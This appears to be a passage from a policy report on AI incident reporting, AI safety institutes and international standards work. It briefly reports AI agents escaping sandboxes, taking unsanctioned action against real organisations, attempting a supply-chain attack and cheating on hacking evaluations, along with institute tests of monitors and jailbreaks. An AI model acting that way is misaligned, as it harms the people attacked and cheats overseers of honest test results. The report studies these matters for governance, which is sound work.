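| NIS2 | Water company | Dutch CSIRT or other authority | Yes, if the incident is significant |
| EU data protection law | Water company | Dutch data protection authority | Probably, within 72 hours |
| CIRCIA | Water company | CISA | Within 72 hours, if the final rule is in force and covers the incident |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of the remote-access software | CSIRT and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Probably, starting with a warning within 24 hours |
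| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer | AI Office | Disputed; the Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developer | State offices | Probably none, as nobody was hurt |
| US guidance on control incidents | Developer | NIST, the NSA and CISA, and the water company | Voluntary |
| CVE rules | Whoever finds the software flaw | A numbering authority | Voluntary |

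The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements. Its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, according to a 2025 timetable from the law firm Taylor Wessing. After the first warning, the software's maker must send a notification within 72 hours of learning of the exploited flaw, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. But the Act concerns exploitation by a "malicious actor", and the maker could argue that this term doesn't cover a test agent with no ill-intentioned person behind it.

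The water company would file its first reports before anyone knew that an AI was involved. The developer's report would explain the most about the cause, but it is the report the law least clearly requires. No binding rule in the table clearly requires the developer to tell the water company, though the US guidance recommends it.

Even if both companies report, officials may not connect the two accounts. Under NIS2, a CSIRT passes information about cross-border incidents to ENISA and to other affected member states, but the reporting article does not mention the AI Office. CISA's new form for cyber incidents covers malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders. An official could file the agent's break-in under hacking and never learn that no human hacker was involved. Adding a question about AI involvement would help officials identify such cases.

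NIS2 also provides that the "mere act of notification" does not increase the organisation's liability, a protection that AI legislators could borrow. It is much weaker than the safe harbour for pilots, because the organisation remains liable for the incident itself and the provision does not expressly stop a court from using the report. Such a limited protection is easier to extend to a developer whose agent caused the damage, but it might not persuade the developer's lawyers that reporting is safe.

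### Databases of AI flaws

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). Like the CVE list, it gives each flaw an identifier and a short description, but it covers ethics and performance as well as security. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities among AVID's public entries, 13 from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none from later years. AVID has the right scope for recording model behaviour, but it has too few entries, and none recent in that count, to fill the CVE list's role for AI yet.

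MITRE, the American non-profit that acts as the CVE Program's secretariat, collects AI incidents through a form linked to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The form accepts reports about any company's AI but concentrates on deliberate attacks. MITRE shares the reports with other organisations rather than publishing them. This suits companies that do not want the public to read about their failures, but outside researchers learn less.

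Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found little consistency. MITRE's form has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, while OpenAI's form for security researchers has seven. Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Most collect only the model's name or leave further details to an open text box. Developers also need to know the model's version and how the person accessed it, since the same model may behave differently on its developer's website and inside another firm's product.

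The researchers built FLARE-AI to reduce this work. A reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the reporter fills in at least six fields, and the software writes a machine-readable report and suggests who should receive it.

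FLARE-AI could save a lot of time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. But the version they released in July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and they had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare the reports that the AI Act requires.

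### Protecting outside researchers

FLARE-AI grew out of a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed three changes:

- researchers would use a standard form for flaws and follow agreed rules of engagement;
- developers would run broad disclosure programmes and give researchers who follow the rules legal protection;
- new infrastructure would distribute each report to everyone affected.

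A coordination centre could distribute reports through subscriptions, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends. For instance, Meta might subscribe to reports labelled with the name of its Llama model, and a government agency might subscribe to those about cybersecurity.

The case for legal protection is that developers' terms of service often prohibit the testing that would reveal a flaw. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach of contract and could lose access to the model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* cites an earlier study of seven leading developers, which found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour.

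Security researchers already have some legal protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main hacking statute. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, has since written a similar promise for companies to make to AI researchers, CyberScoop reports. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

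A company's promise to protect good-faith researchers covers only the systems it owns or controls. A researcher testing whether a jailbreak works on five developers' models is fully protected only if all five adopt the promise. This limit matters because flaws shared across models are the most important to report widely. A statute could protect researchers regardless of which companies adopt the promise, but legislators would have to define good faith carefully, or a criminal caught breaking into a system could claim to be testing it.

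Many companies have not taken the simpler step of giving researchers somewhere to report flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no disclosure channel. Only 17 per cent made clear which AI flaws they would accept reports about, while 44 per cent had a channel but did not mention AI flaws. The remaining 39 per cent either rejected reports about AI flaws or had no channel.

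### Duplicate duties, silence and unused reports

Cybersecurity has had longer than AI to accumulate overlapping rules. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, utilities were still complaining in 2026 that one incident could require reports to several agencies with different deadlines and definitions. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA to the existing rules, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). There are still few enough AI reporting laws that legislators could agree on a single form before they pass more.

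Victims of cyberattacks often do not report them. Officials can seldom measure how often this happens, but in 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see whom it had attacked. Only about 20 per cent of the victims had reported to law enforcement. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked, but a company may not notice that an AI agent has entered its systems, so voluntary reports from victims could reveal an even smaller share of AI incidents.

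Collecting information does not guarantee that anyone will use it. CISA runs a service that lets organisations automatically share technical signs of attacks, such as the addresses of hostile computers. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of signs shared had fallen by 93 per cent in two years. Vulnerability reports have a better record. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure greatly speeds up the release of patches. One likely reason is that a vulnerability report goes to a company that can fix the flaw and comes with a date by which the flaw will be made public.

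That system is now under strain, partly because AI makes flaws easier to find. Participants in a July 2026 meeting said that their workloads had risen sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). The CVE Program asks researchers to use AI to judge whether a flaw is likely to matter in real installations, and not to assign a number if an attack would require a set-up that is unsupported or has no meaningful security relevance. An office that receives AI incident reports will need a similar filter, but it can't simply discard reports of minor incidents, because a harmless escape from a test may be the only warning of a serious escape.

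## What national AI safety institutes do

Few people in government outside the AI safety institutes can judge a developer's account of an escaped agent. But governments set up these institutes mainly to test models, and most of the institutes have no power to require developers to provide a model or an incident report.

### Origins at the Bletchley summit

National AI safety institutes were mainly a British idea. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to study the most advanced models. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The institute launched in November, at the same time as an international summit at Bletchley Park where governments signed a declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States announced its own institute the same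 month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the institutes of Japan, the UK and the US as technical government bodies that dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They mainly tested AI models, and they also did research, worked on standards, and cooperated with other governments and industry. The EU's AI Office does similar testing through its safety unit, but it also enforces the AI Act.

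The table compares eight institutes with the AI Office. The funding figures for the United States, Singapore, Canada and the EU come from Araujo and colleagues (2024). They cover different periods and activities, so they are only a rough guide to size.

| Jurisdiction | Current name | Founded | Parent body | Known staff or funding | Can compel companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | No |
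| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | November 2023 | NIST | $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024 | No |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | – | No |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up the centre in 2022 | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | – | No |
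| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | Federal industry department | C$50 million | No |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | – | No |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | – | No |
| European Union | AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Yes |

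### Testing, research and guidance

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most extensive published record. It had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by mid-2026, according to its parent department's annual report, DSIT (2026). To measure hacking skill, for example, its staff put a model in a simulated computer network and see how much of a multi-step attack the model can complete. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

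Evaluation results depend heavily on the method. AISI found that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a test with a low limit can make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026, it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers therefore have to examine what a model did as well as count its successes, and incident investigators need the same skill.

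Some of AISI's research in early 2026 concerned the kinds of failure that caused trouble that summer. In March it published tests of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. In April it reported that an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform had worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator, despite the institute's precautions. AISI also tries to defeat the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their models, which gives it some idea of what those systems would miss.

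The American centre publishes more formal guidance, including the October 2026 guidance on control incidents. NIST says the centre's draft on measuring "uplift" is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The centre also assesses foreign models, such as those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

The institutes exchange what they learn. In May 2026, AISI signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings. In July, AISI and the American centre published a joint assessment of the hacking capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Sharing results means fewer governments have to repeat the same expensive tests, but it also makes them depend on the same few testers.

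### Changes of name and emphasis

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. AISI's research is still broader than its new name suggests, and its listed subjects include alignment, human oversight of AI and AI's influence on people's views.

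The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), meant to serve as industry's main government contact for testing. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who said the core mission was continuing under a new name.

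At the end of September 2026, President Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts regard the new term as more aspirational than accurate. The centre could be renamed again under a June 2026 House bill, which would have the Commerce Department set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST (House Science Committee, 2026). More usefully, the bill would give the centre a basis in statute, which a later Commerce Secretary could not remove alone.

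The institutes' tests have changed less than their names. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and they were still working together in July 2026. But the American centre's stated duties have changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page limits the centre's evaluations to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. The centre's other listed duties include opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

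These duties could make it harder for other governments to rely on the centre's judgement. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems in another country, officials there might wonder whether a body charged with protecting American companies from foreign rules would describe the failure fully. They might have this suspicion even if the centre's technical staff did honest work.

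### The international network

Institutes from several countries formed a network in November 2024 and held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although India has an institute.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name also drops the word "safety", and the members now concentrate on how to measure AI systems reliably. Measurement is a narrower subject than safety, but governments can agree on testing methods even when their views on regulation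 differ.

The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's main subjects: choosing a test that fits the question, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping adequate logs. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

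### What the joint tests found

The network has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff each tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in several languages. They recorded every choice that might affect the score, such as the randomness of the model's answers and the limit on answer length. They used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The aim was to compare the testers' methods, because a difference between two countries' scores for the same model may come from the test.

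The exercise that followed, which the network dates to February 2025, examined whether models stay safe in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the design:

1. The institutes chose two models with downloadable weights, so they did not need a developer's permission.
2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts. With English, the test covered ten languages, including Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.
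3. The prompts asked for help with violent and non-violent crime, breaches of privacy and copying protected work, or tried to get around the model's safeguards.
4. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language also reviewed answers.

The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The software judge was also more reliable in some languages than in others, so a country that relied on it alone could misjudge whether a model was safe. The institutes concluded that evaluators need translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human reviewers. For instance, a literal translation of a question about tax fraud might refer to a form that doesn't exist in Kenya, and the model's muddled answer could then look like a refusal.

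In July 2025 the institutes tested AI agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They gave each agent a choice of tools and told it to plan before using them. Language models then judged the full record of each agent's actions, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Because methods for testing agents were still new, the institutes focused on what could go wrong with the tests rather than on ranking the models.

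An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to test models alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) compares what each member did. In the multilingual exercise and the hacking test that accompanied it, Singapore ran the main multilingual tests, Britain ran the hacking tests, and Japan and Australia ran tests of their own. There is no record that France or the EU's AI Office ran a model. France supplied a set of hacking tasks and reviewed the French answers, and the AI Office had no credited authors.

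The AI Office was running hacking tests itself by the agent exercise five months later, and had four credited authors. Little is recorded about its earlier role, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The exercises seem to be a practical way for a new institute to learn, and they show which members could help investigate an incident now.

### Access depends on goodwill

AISI can test unreleased models only with their developers' permission. It has agreements with the major developers, but no law requires them to give it access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can no longer take this access for granted.

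In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

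Access returned after 17 days. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day a British minister said that AISI was testing the latest models.

Even in an interruption as short as seventeen days, a developer can release a model, and AISI's warning about a dangerous ability may then come too late to affect the release. The episode also showed that the institute can lose access through no fault of its own, because of a decision in a country where it has no authority.

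British MPs want to replace voluntary cooperation with legal requirements. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's AI rules, including no legal powers to obtain models and no mandatory incident reporting. The committee noted that such cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when the institute disagrees with them about a model's safety.

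According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the British government had already proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a law would help because Britain could fine an American company that does business there or restrict its sales. But Britain could not make the White House change its position, and a company given conflicting instructions by two governments might well obey its home government.

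Any institute can test models with downloadable weights without the developer's permission. In 2026 AISI found that the best of these models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute with no developer agreements could therefore study much of what the leading models can do, but several months late and only after release.

### Whether institutes should receive incident reports

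The case for sending incident reports to an institute is that its staff can check them. If a developer reported that an agent left its test environment because of a badly configured network, officials at a general emergency office would probably have to accept that explanation. An institute that had tested the same model could look for similar behaviour in its own records, rerun the task on a properly configured network and see whether the agent still tried to leave. If it did, fixing the network would not be enough.

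The United States has partly adopted this arrangement, since the October guidance gives developers a voluntary way to report to NIST. Britain may follow. In October the government said that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and that it would consider how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) does not specify who would receive the reports.

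AISI has also been the operator in an incident. In late summer 2026, it disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". By 1 October it had made security changes to its tests. Later that month it published an examination of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software the victim relies on. AISI deserves credit for publishing this account, but the incident raises the awkward question of who would investigate an institute that was also the national investigator. Aviation investigators must be independent of the regulator to avoid a similar conflict of interest.

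A milder form of the conflict would arise more often. If AISI had tested a model before release and missed a dangerous tendency, a later incident would reveal AISI's mistake as well as the developer's. AISI might then be reluctant to examine its earlier test closely.

The usual objection to a reporting role is that it could make developers trust AISI less. They give it early access to their models and show it how they build them, and they may stop if it can use what it learns against them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent body without regulatory powers, because regulating would threaten its status as a trusted technical adviser. ControlAI, a campaign group, instead wants AISI to become a regulator that enforces safety standards, because companies' promises remain voluntary.

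The two proposals disagree about regulation, but an institute could receive reports without regulating anyone. Pilots have reported to NASA for 50 years because it cannot punish them. AISI cannot punish developers either, so it could plausibly receive their reports of near misses. It would first need more independence. AISI belongs to a government department that also sponsors technology businesses and writes laws about them, and a developer's lawyers would want to know which officials could read a report.

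September's events weaken the argument from trust. AISI had given the developers no obvious reason to distrust it, yet it lost access at the White House's request. If goodwill is this fragile, Britain gives up less by adding a legal duty than the Tony Blair Institute fears. But developers often volunteer more useful information than a law can make them provide. It is much harder to legally require engineers to mention a worry they haven't written down than to require a company to hand over a model.

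Handling reports would also take up scarce staff time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should avoid overstretching its technical experts, its most important asset. A hundred specialists could study a few serious escapes a year, but they could not read thousands of chatbot complaints and keep testing new models, so another office would have to sort the reports first.

### A government body that acts on security threats

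*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), published before the wave of agent incidents, proposes a more ambitious plan for a government agency that would receive reports, contain the damage and order changes. Ortega, who works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, took the design from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

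Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The argument would consist of specific claims, each supported by evidence. Any later event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm.

Suppose the developer claims that its model cannot help a programmer with no security training to find and exploit a flaw in realistic software. Three months after release, a student uses the model to do that on her own computer and publishes the result. Nobody is harmed, so the EU and California would not require a report. Under Ortega's plan, the developer would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of finding out, because one of its claims now looks false. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the developer's records, and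 find out why the earlier evidence was wrong. It could then require every relevant developer to strengthen its safeguards, including those whose models had not failed yet.

This definition avoids the argument over how much harm is "serious", and it covers many near misses without requiring reports of every odd answer. Each incident also tests the developer's own reasoning. The weakness is that the developer writes the claims. Vague claims are harder to contradict, so a company that promised little would have fewer incidents to report unless the agency could reject a poor case before release.

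Ortega's plan also covers only models that the public can already use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so the plan as written would not have applied to them. He notes that developers could in principle also write such cases for internal use, and after 2026 that extension looks more urgent than the original proposal.

An institute with all these powers would be a regulator, and companies would probably share less with it voluntarily. A government could instead give the power to order changes to a regulator and ask the institute only for technical analysis. Companies would still worry that anything they showed the institute might reach the regulator. To address this, the law could bar the regulator from using material a developer shared for voluntary testing, while leaving it free to demand the same facts through its own powers. Australia places similar limits on how agencies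 may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks.

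## How institutes' work enters international standards

AI safety institutes cannot require anyone to use their testing methods. If a method becomes part of an international standard, however, buyers can write it into contracts and governments can refer to it in law. Standardization often takes two to three years and needs the support of dozens of national standards bodies. No document that began in an AI safety institute appears to have completed the process yet, although other government agencies have related texts in progress.

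### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO works on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. Each country has one member in each organisation, such as BSI for Britain in ISO. Within a committee, some national bodies are participating members, who vote at every stage, and others are observers. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their joint directives:

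1. A national body, another committee or certain outside organisations propose a project. Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The project needs two-thirds of those voting, and in a large committee at least five of its supporters must nominate experts to work on it.
2. The experts write a working draft.
3. Committee members have at least eight weeks to comment on a committee draft. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which does not have to be unanimous.
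4. All national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the next draft, a stage called the enquiry.
5. If the text needs technical changes after the enquiry, national bodies usually vote again over six weeks. Nobody can make technical changes after that.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

A draft passes the votes in steps 4 and 5 if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If only 30 participating members vote, 21 for and nine against, the draft has 70 per cent of their votes but fails because 30 per cent of all votes are against it. If six other national bodies also vote in favour, the share against falls to 25 per cent and the draft passes.

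The voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks unless the committee shortens or skips any, and writing the text takes longer. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though the limit can be extended once by up to a year. AI projects have needed much of that time. In October 2024, a working group on trustworthy AI listed two projects to move to a 36-month schedule, one from 24 months and the other from 18 (Filip, 2024, *Opening Plenary Report*).

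Committees can also publish less formal documents more quickly. A Technical Specification is for a subject that is still developing, and the finished text needs only a two-thirds majority in a single eight-week vote. A Publicly Available Specification is for urgent needs and requires a simple majority. A committee can use this type to adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published.

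### Who writes AI standards

In August 2024, SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, had 39 participating members, 26 observers, 31 published standards and 35 more in progress, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024). Its early work focused on terminology, risk management and other general subjects rather than on the most advanced models.

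JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission originally set an April 2025 deadline for these standards and later moved it to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the European Union.

According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, approved a framework in December 2025 for assessing foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. Fort cites critics who say the ITU's loose procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and notes that some major American companies have stopped taking part.

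The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association with its own standards arm. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) uses two of IEEE's AI standards as examples, one on measuring the transparency of autonomous systems and one on testing the robustness of image recognition. IEEE's participants come disproportionately from the United States.

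### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The EU has the strongest legal route. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and harmonised standards supply the detail. If the European Commission finds that a standard accurately reflects the law, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then receive a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume they meet the legal requirements it covers unless there is evidence that they do not. Other companies can comply in their own way, but they must show that their approach meets the requirements.

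EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, was the first standard to complete this route. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. The EU AI Act requires a high-risk provider's quality management system to include procedures for reporting serious incidents, so a regulator can check before an incident occurs whether the provider is ready to report it.

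Tying a law to standards can also delay the law. Late standards were one reason the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI.

Procurement can have a similar effect without a new law. If a health ministry buys chatbots only from companies that follow a particular testing standard, any company that wants the contract has to follow the standard.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also favour international standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A country that adopts an international test is presumed not to be creating an unnecessary barrier to trade, but it may have to justify a test of its own to its trading partners. The agreement covers goods, so it is unclear how far it applies to an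 AI model that customers use over the internet.

### How an institute can take part

An institute has no seat of its own at ISO, because each country has only one member. It can advise its national standards body or persuade that body to nominate the institute's staff as experts. In 2024 Fort found that institutes had mostly been absent from SC 42's work. Michael Garris of NIST, which houses the American institute, now edits SC 42's draft standard on AI incident reports.

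An institute can also publish a method and hope that others adopt it. Japan's AI Safety Institute has extended cybersecurity incident response to AI systems, and Nimura presented its approach in *AI-IRS* (2026) at NIST's May workshop on AI incidents. Publishing a method this way is quick because it doesn't require a vote, but adoption is voluntary.

NIST is trying a third approach, which it calls "zero drafts". Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* explains that people who work on AI standards want them sooner and want a wider range of experts to contribute. These aims usually conflict, since more participants mean more comments to settle. NIST therefore collects comments first, publishes an outline and then a full draft, and plans to give the finished text to a standards body as a proposal, which the body can still change.

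The first zero draft, on public documentation for AI models and datasets, came out in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September and does not appear to have submitted the text to a standards body yet. Investigators could use such documentation after an incident.

Institutes can also write guidance together. The members of the international network could ask SC 42 to adopt their July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators as a Publicly Available Specification. Adoption might take months rather than years, but there is no public sign that they have asked.

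### Singapore's testing guide on its way to ISO

Singapore offers the clearest example of a government testing method moving towards an international standard. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's digital agency, wrote a "starter kit" for testing the safety and reliability of applications built on large language models. IMDA is not the country's AI safety institute, but it has done much of the same kind of testing work.

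Singapore then based a proposal to SC 42, numbered ISO/IEC 42119-8, on the kit and its earlier testing tools. The proposal covers red teaming and benchmarking (giving different systems the same scored tasks). According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the proposal was on the agenda for SC 42's April 2026 meeting in Singapore, where more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were expected.

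ISO has not yet published the document. It lists it as an approved project for a Technical Specification, although Singapore's announcement called it a new international standard. The working group has a draft, but the experts still have to agree on the text, and two-thirds of the participating members voting must then approve it.

Its scope is also narrower than the announcement suggests, because it covers only systems that take a written prompt and answer in text. It could help hospitals test a chatbot that recommends drug doses, because their testers could all run the same questions and record the answers in the same way. But an agent that finds passwords and runs programs does more than answer in text, so the document would be little use for testing the kind of behaviour that caused the 2026 break-ins.

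### Standards for AI incidents

The main project on incident reporting is ISO/IEC 25870. The OECD presented its common reporting form to SC 42 in spring 2025 and asked the committee to make it an international standard. The form came from a group of more than 60 experts whose co-chairs included NIST and the European Commission, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*. The proposal argued that the work was urgent because countries would otherwise design incompatible forms that would be much harder to align later.

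Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* reported that the standard was still a working draft in May 2026. The project had started in July 2025, and publication was planned for 19 October 2027. The experts had expanded the OECD's 29 items to 36 while trying to keep the two versions compatible. They had also compared the draft with other systems, including the CVE list, American and European reporting rules for medical devices, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

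The draft defines an incident as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm". It explicitly includes near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards. In the invented hospital case, the wrong dose would count as an incident even though the nurse stopped it. If governments copied this definition into law unchanged, they would require many more reports than the EU does now.

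The draft does not say which incidents companies must report, who should report them or to whom. It leaves those decisions to governments, which could adopt the draft without changing their reporting thresholds.

Several other documents deal with parts of the problem.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25870 | What an AI incident report should contain | Working draft in May 2026 |
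| ISO/IEC/IEEE 23612 | Managing incidents in software generally | Published May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Record-keeping for high-risk AI, including events to log for monitoring after release | Draft, at the enquiry stage in 2026 |
| ITU-T J.AIID-IBC | A common format for databases of AI incidents in cable networks | Draft in June 2026 |
| Coalition for Secure AI framework | Responding to AI incidents | Published March 2026, but not a formal standard |

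ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Incident management* (2026) covers problems in both development and operation. It can help a company organise its response, but it is not specific to AI. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), which covers logging, may help investigators more, because they need logs whatever form the incident report takes.

India's Department of Telecommunications proposed the ITU text in September 2025 and submitted a revision in June 2026 (*Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC*, 2026). Agarwal, who works for the department, and Nene had argued that incident reporting lacked standard categories and procedures in most countries. A format for one industry can include details that a general form omits, such as a fault in the software that controls access to television channels. But if each industry designs its own format, comparing incidents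 across industries will be harder.

The industry framework, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), is available to companies now, but the ISO form is not. NIST plans its own guidance on response. In May, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) divided the work between attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. That summer's control incidents did not fit neatly into either category, because an agent can escape its limits without being attacked and before it does any harm. The October guidance on control incidents partly filled this gap.

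### Fort's three models

Kristina Fort proposed three ways for institutes to work on standards together. The first would be a group of the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the EU agreed to at an AI summit in May 2024. The second would bring together the United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories. The third would work through SC 42, which is open to a much wider range of countries. She rated each for responsiveness (how well it could keep up with AI), legitimacy and technical expertise.

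| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Fort's example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Globally inclusive | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (understanding how models work inside) |

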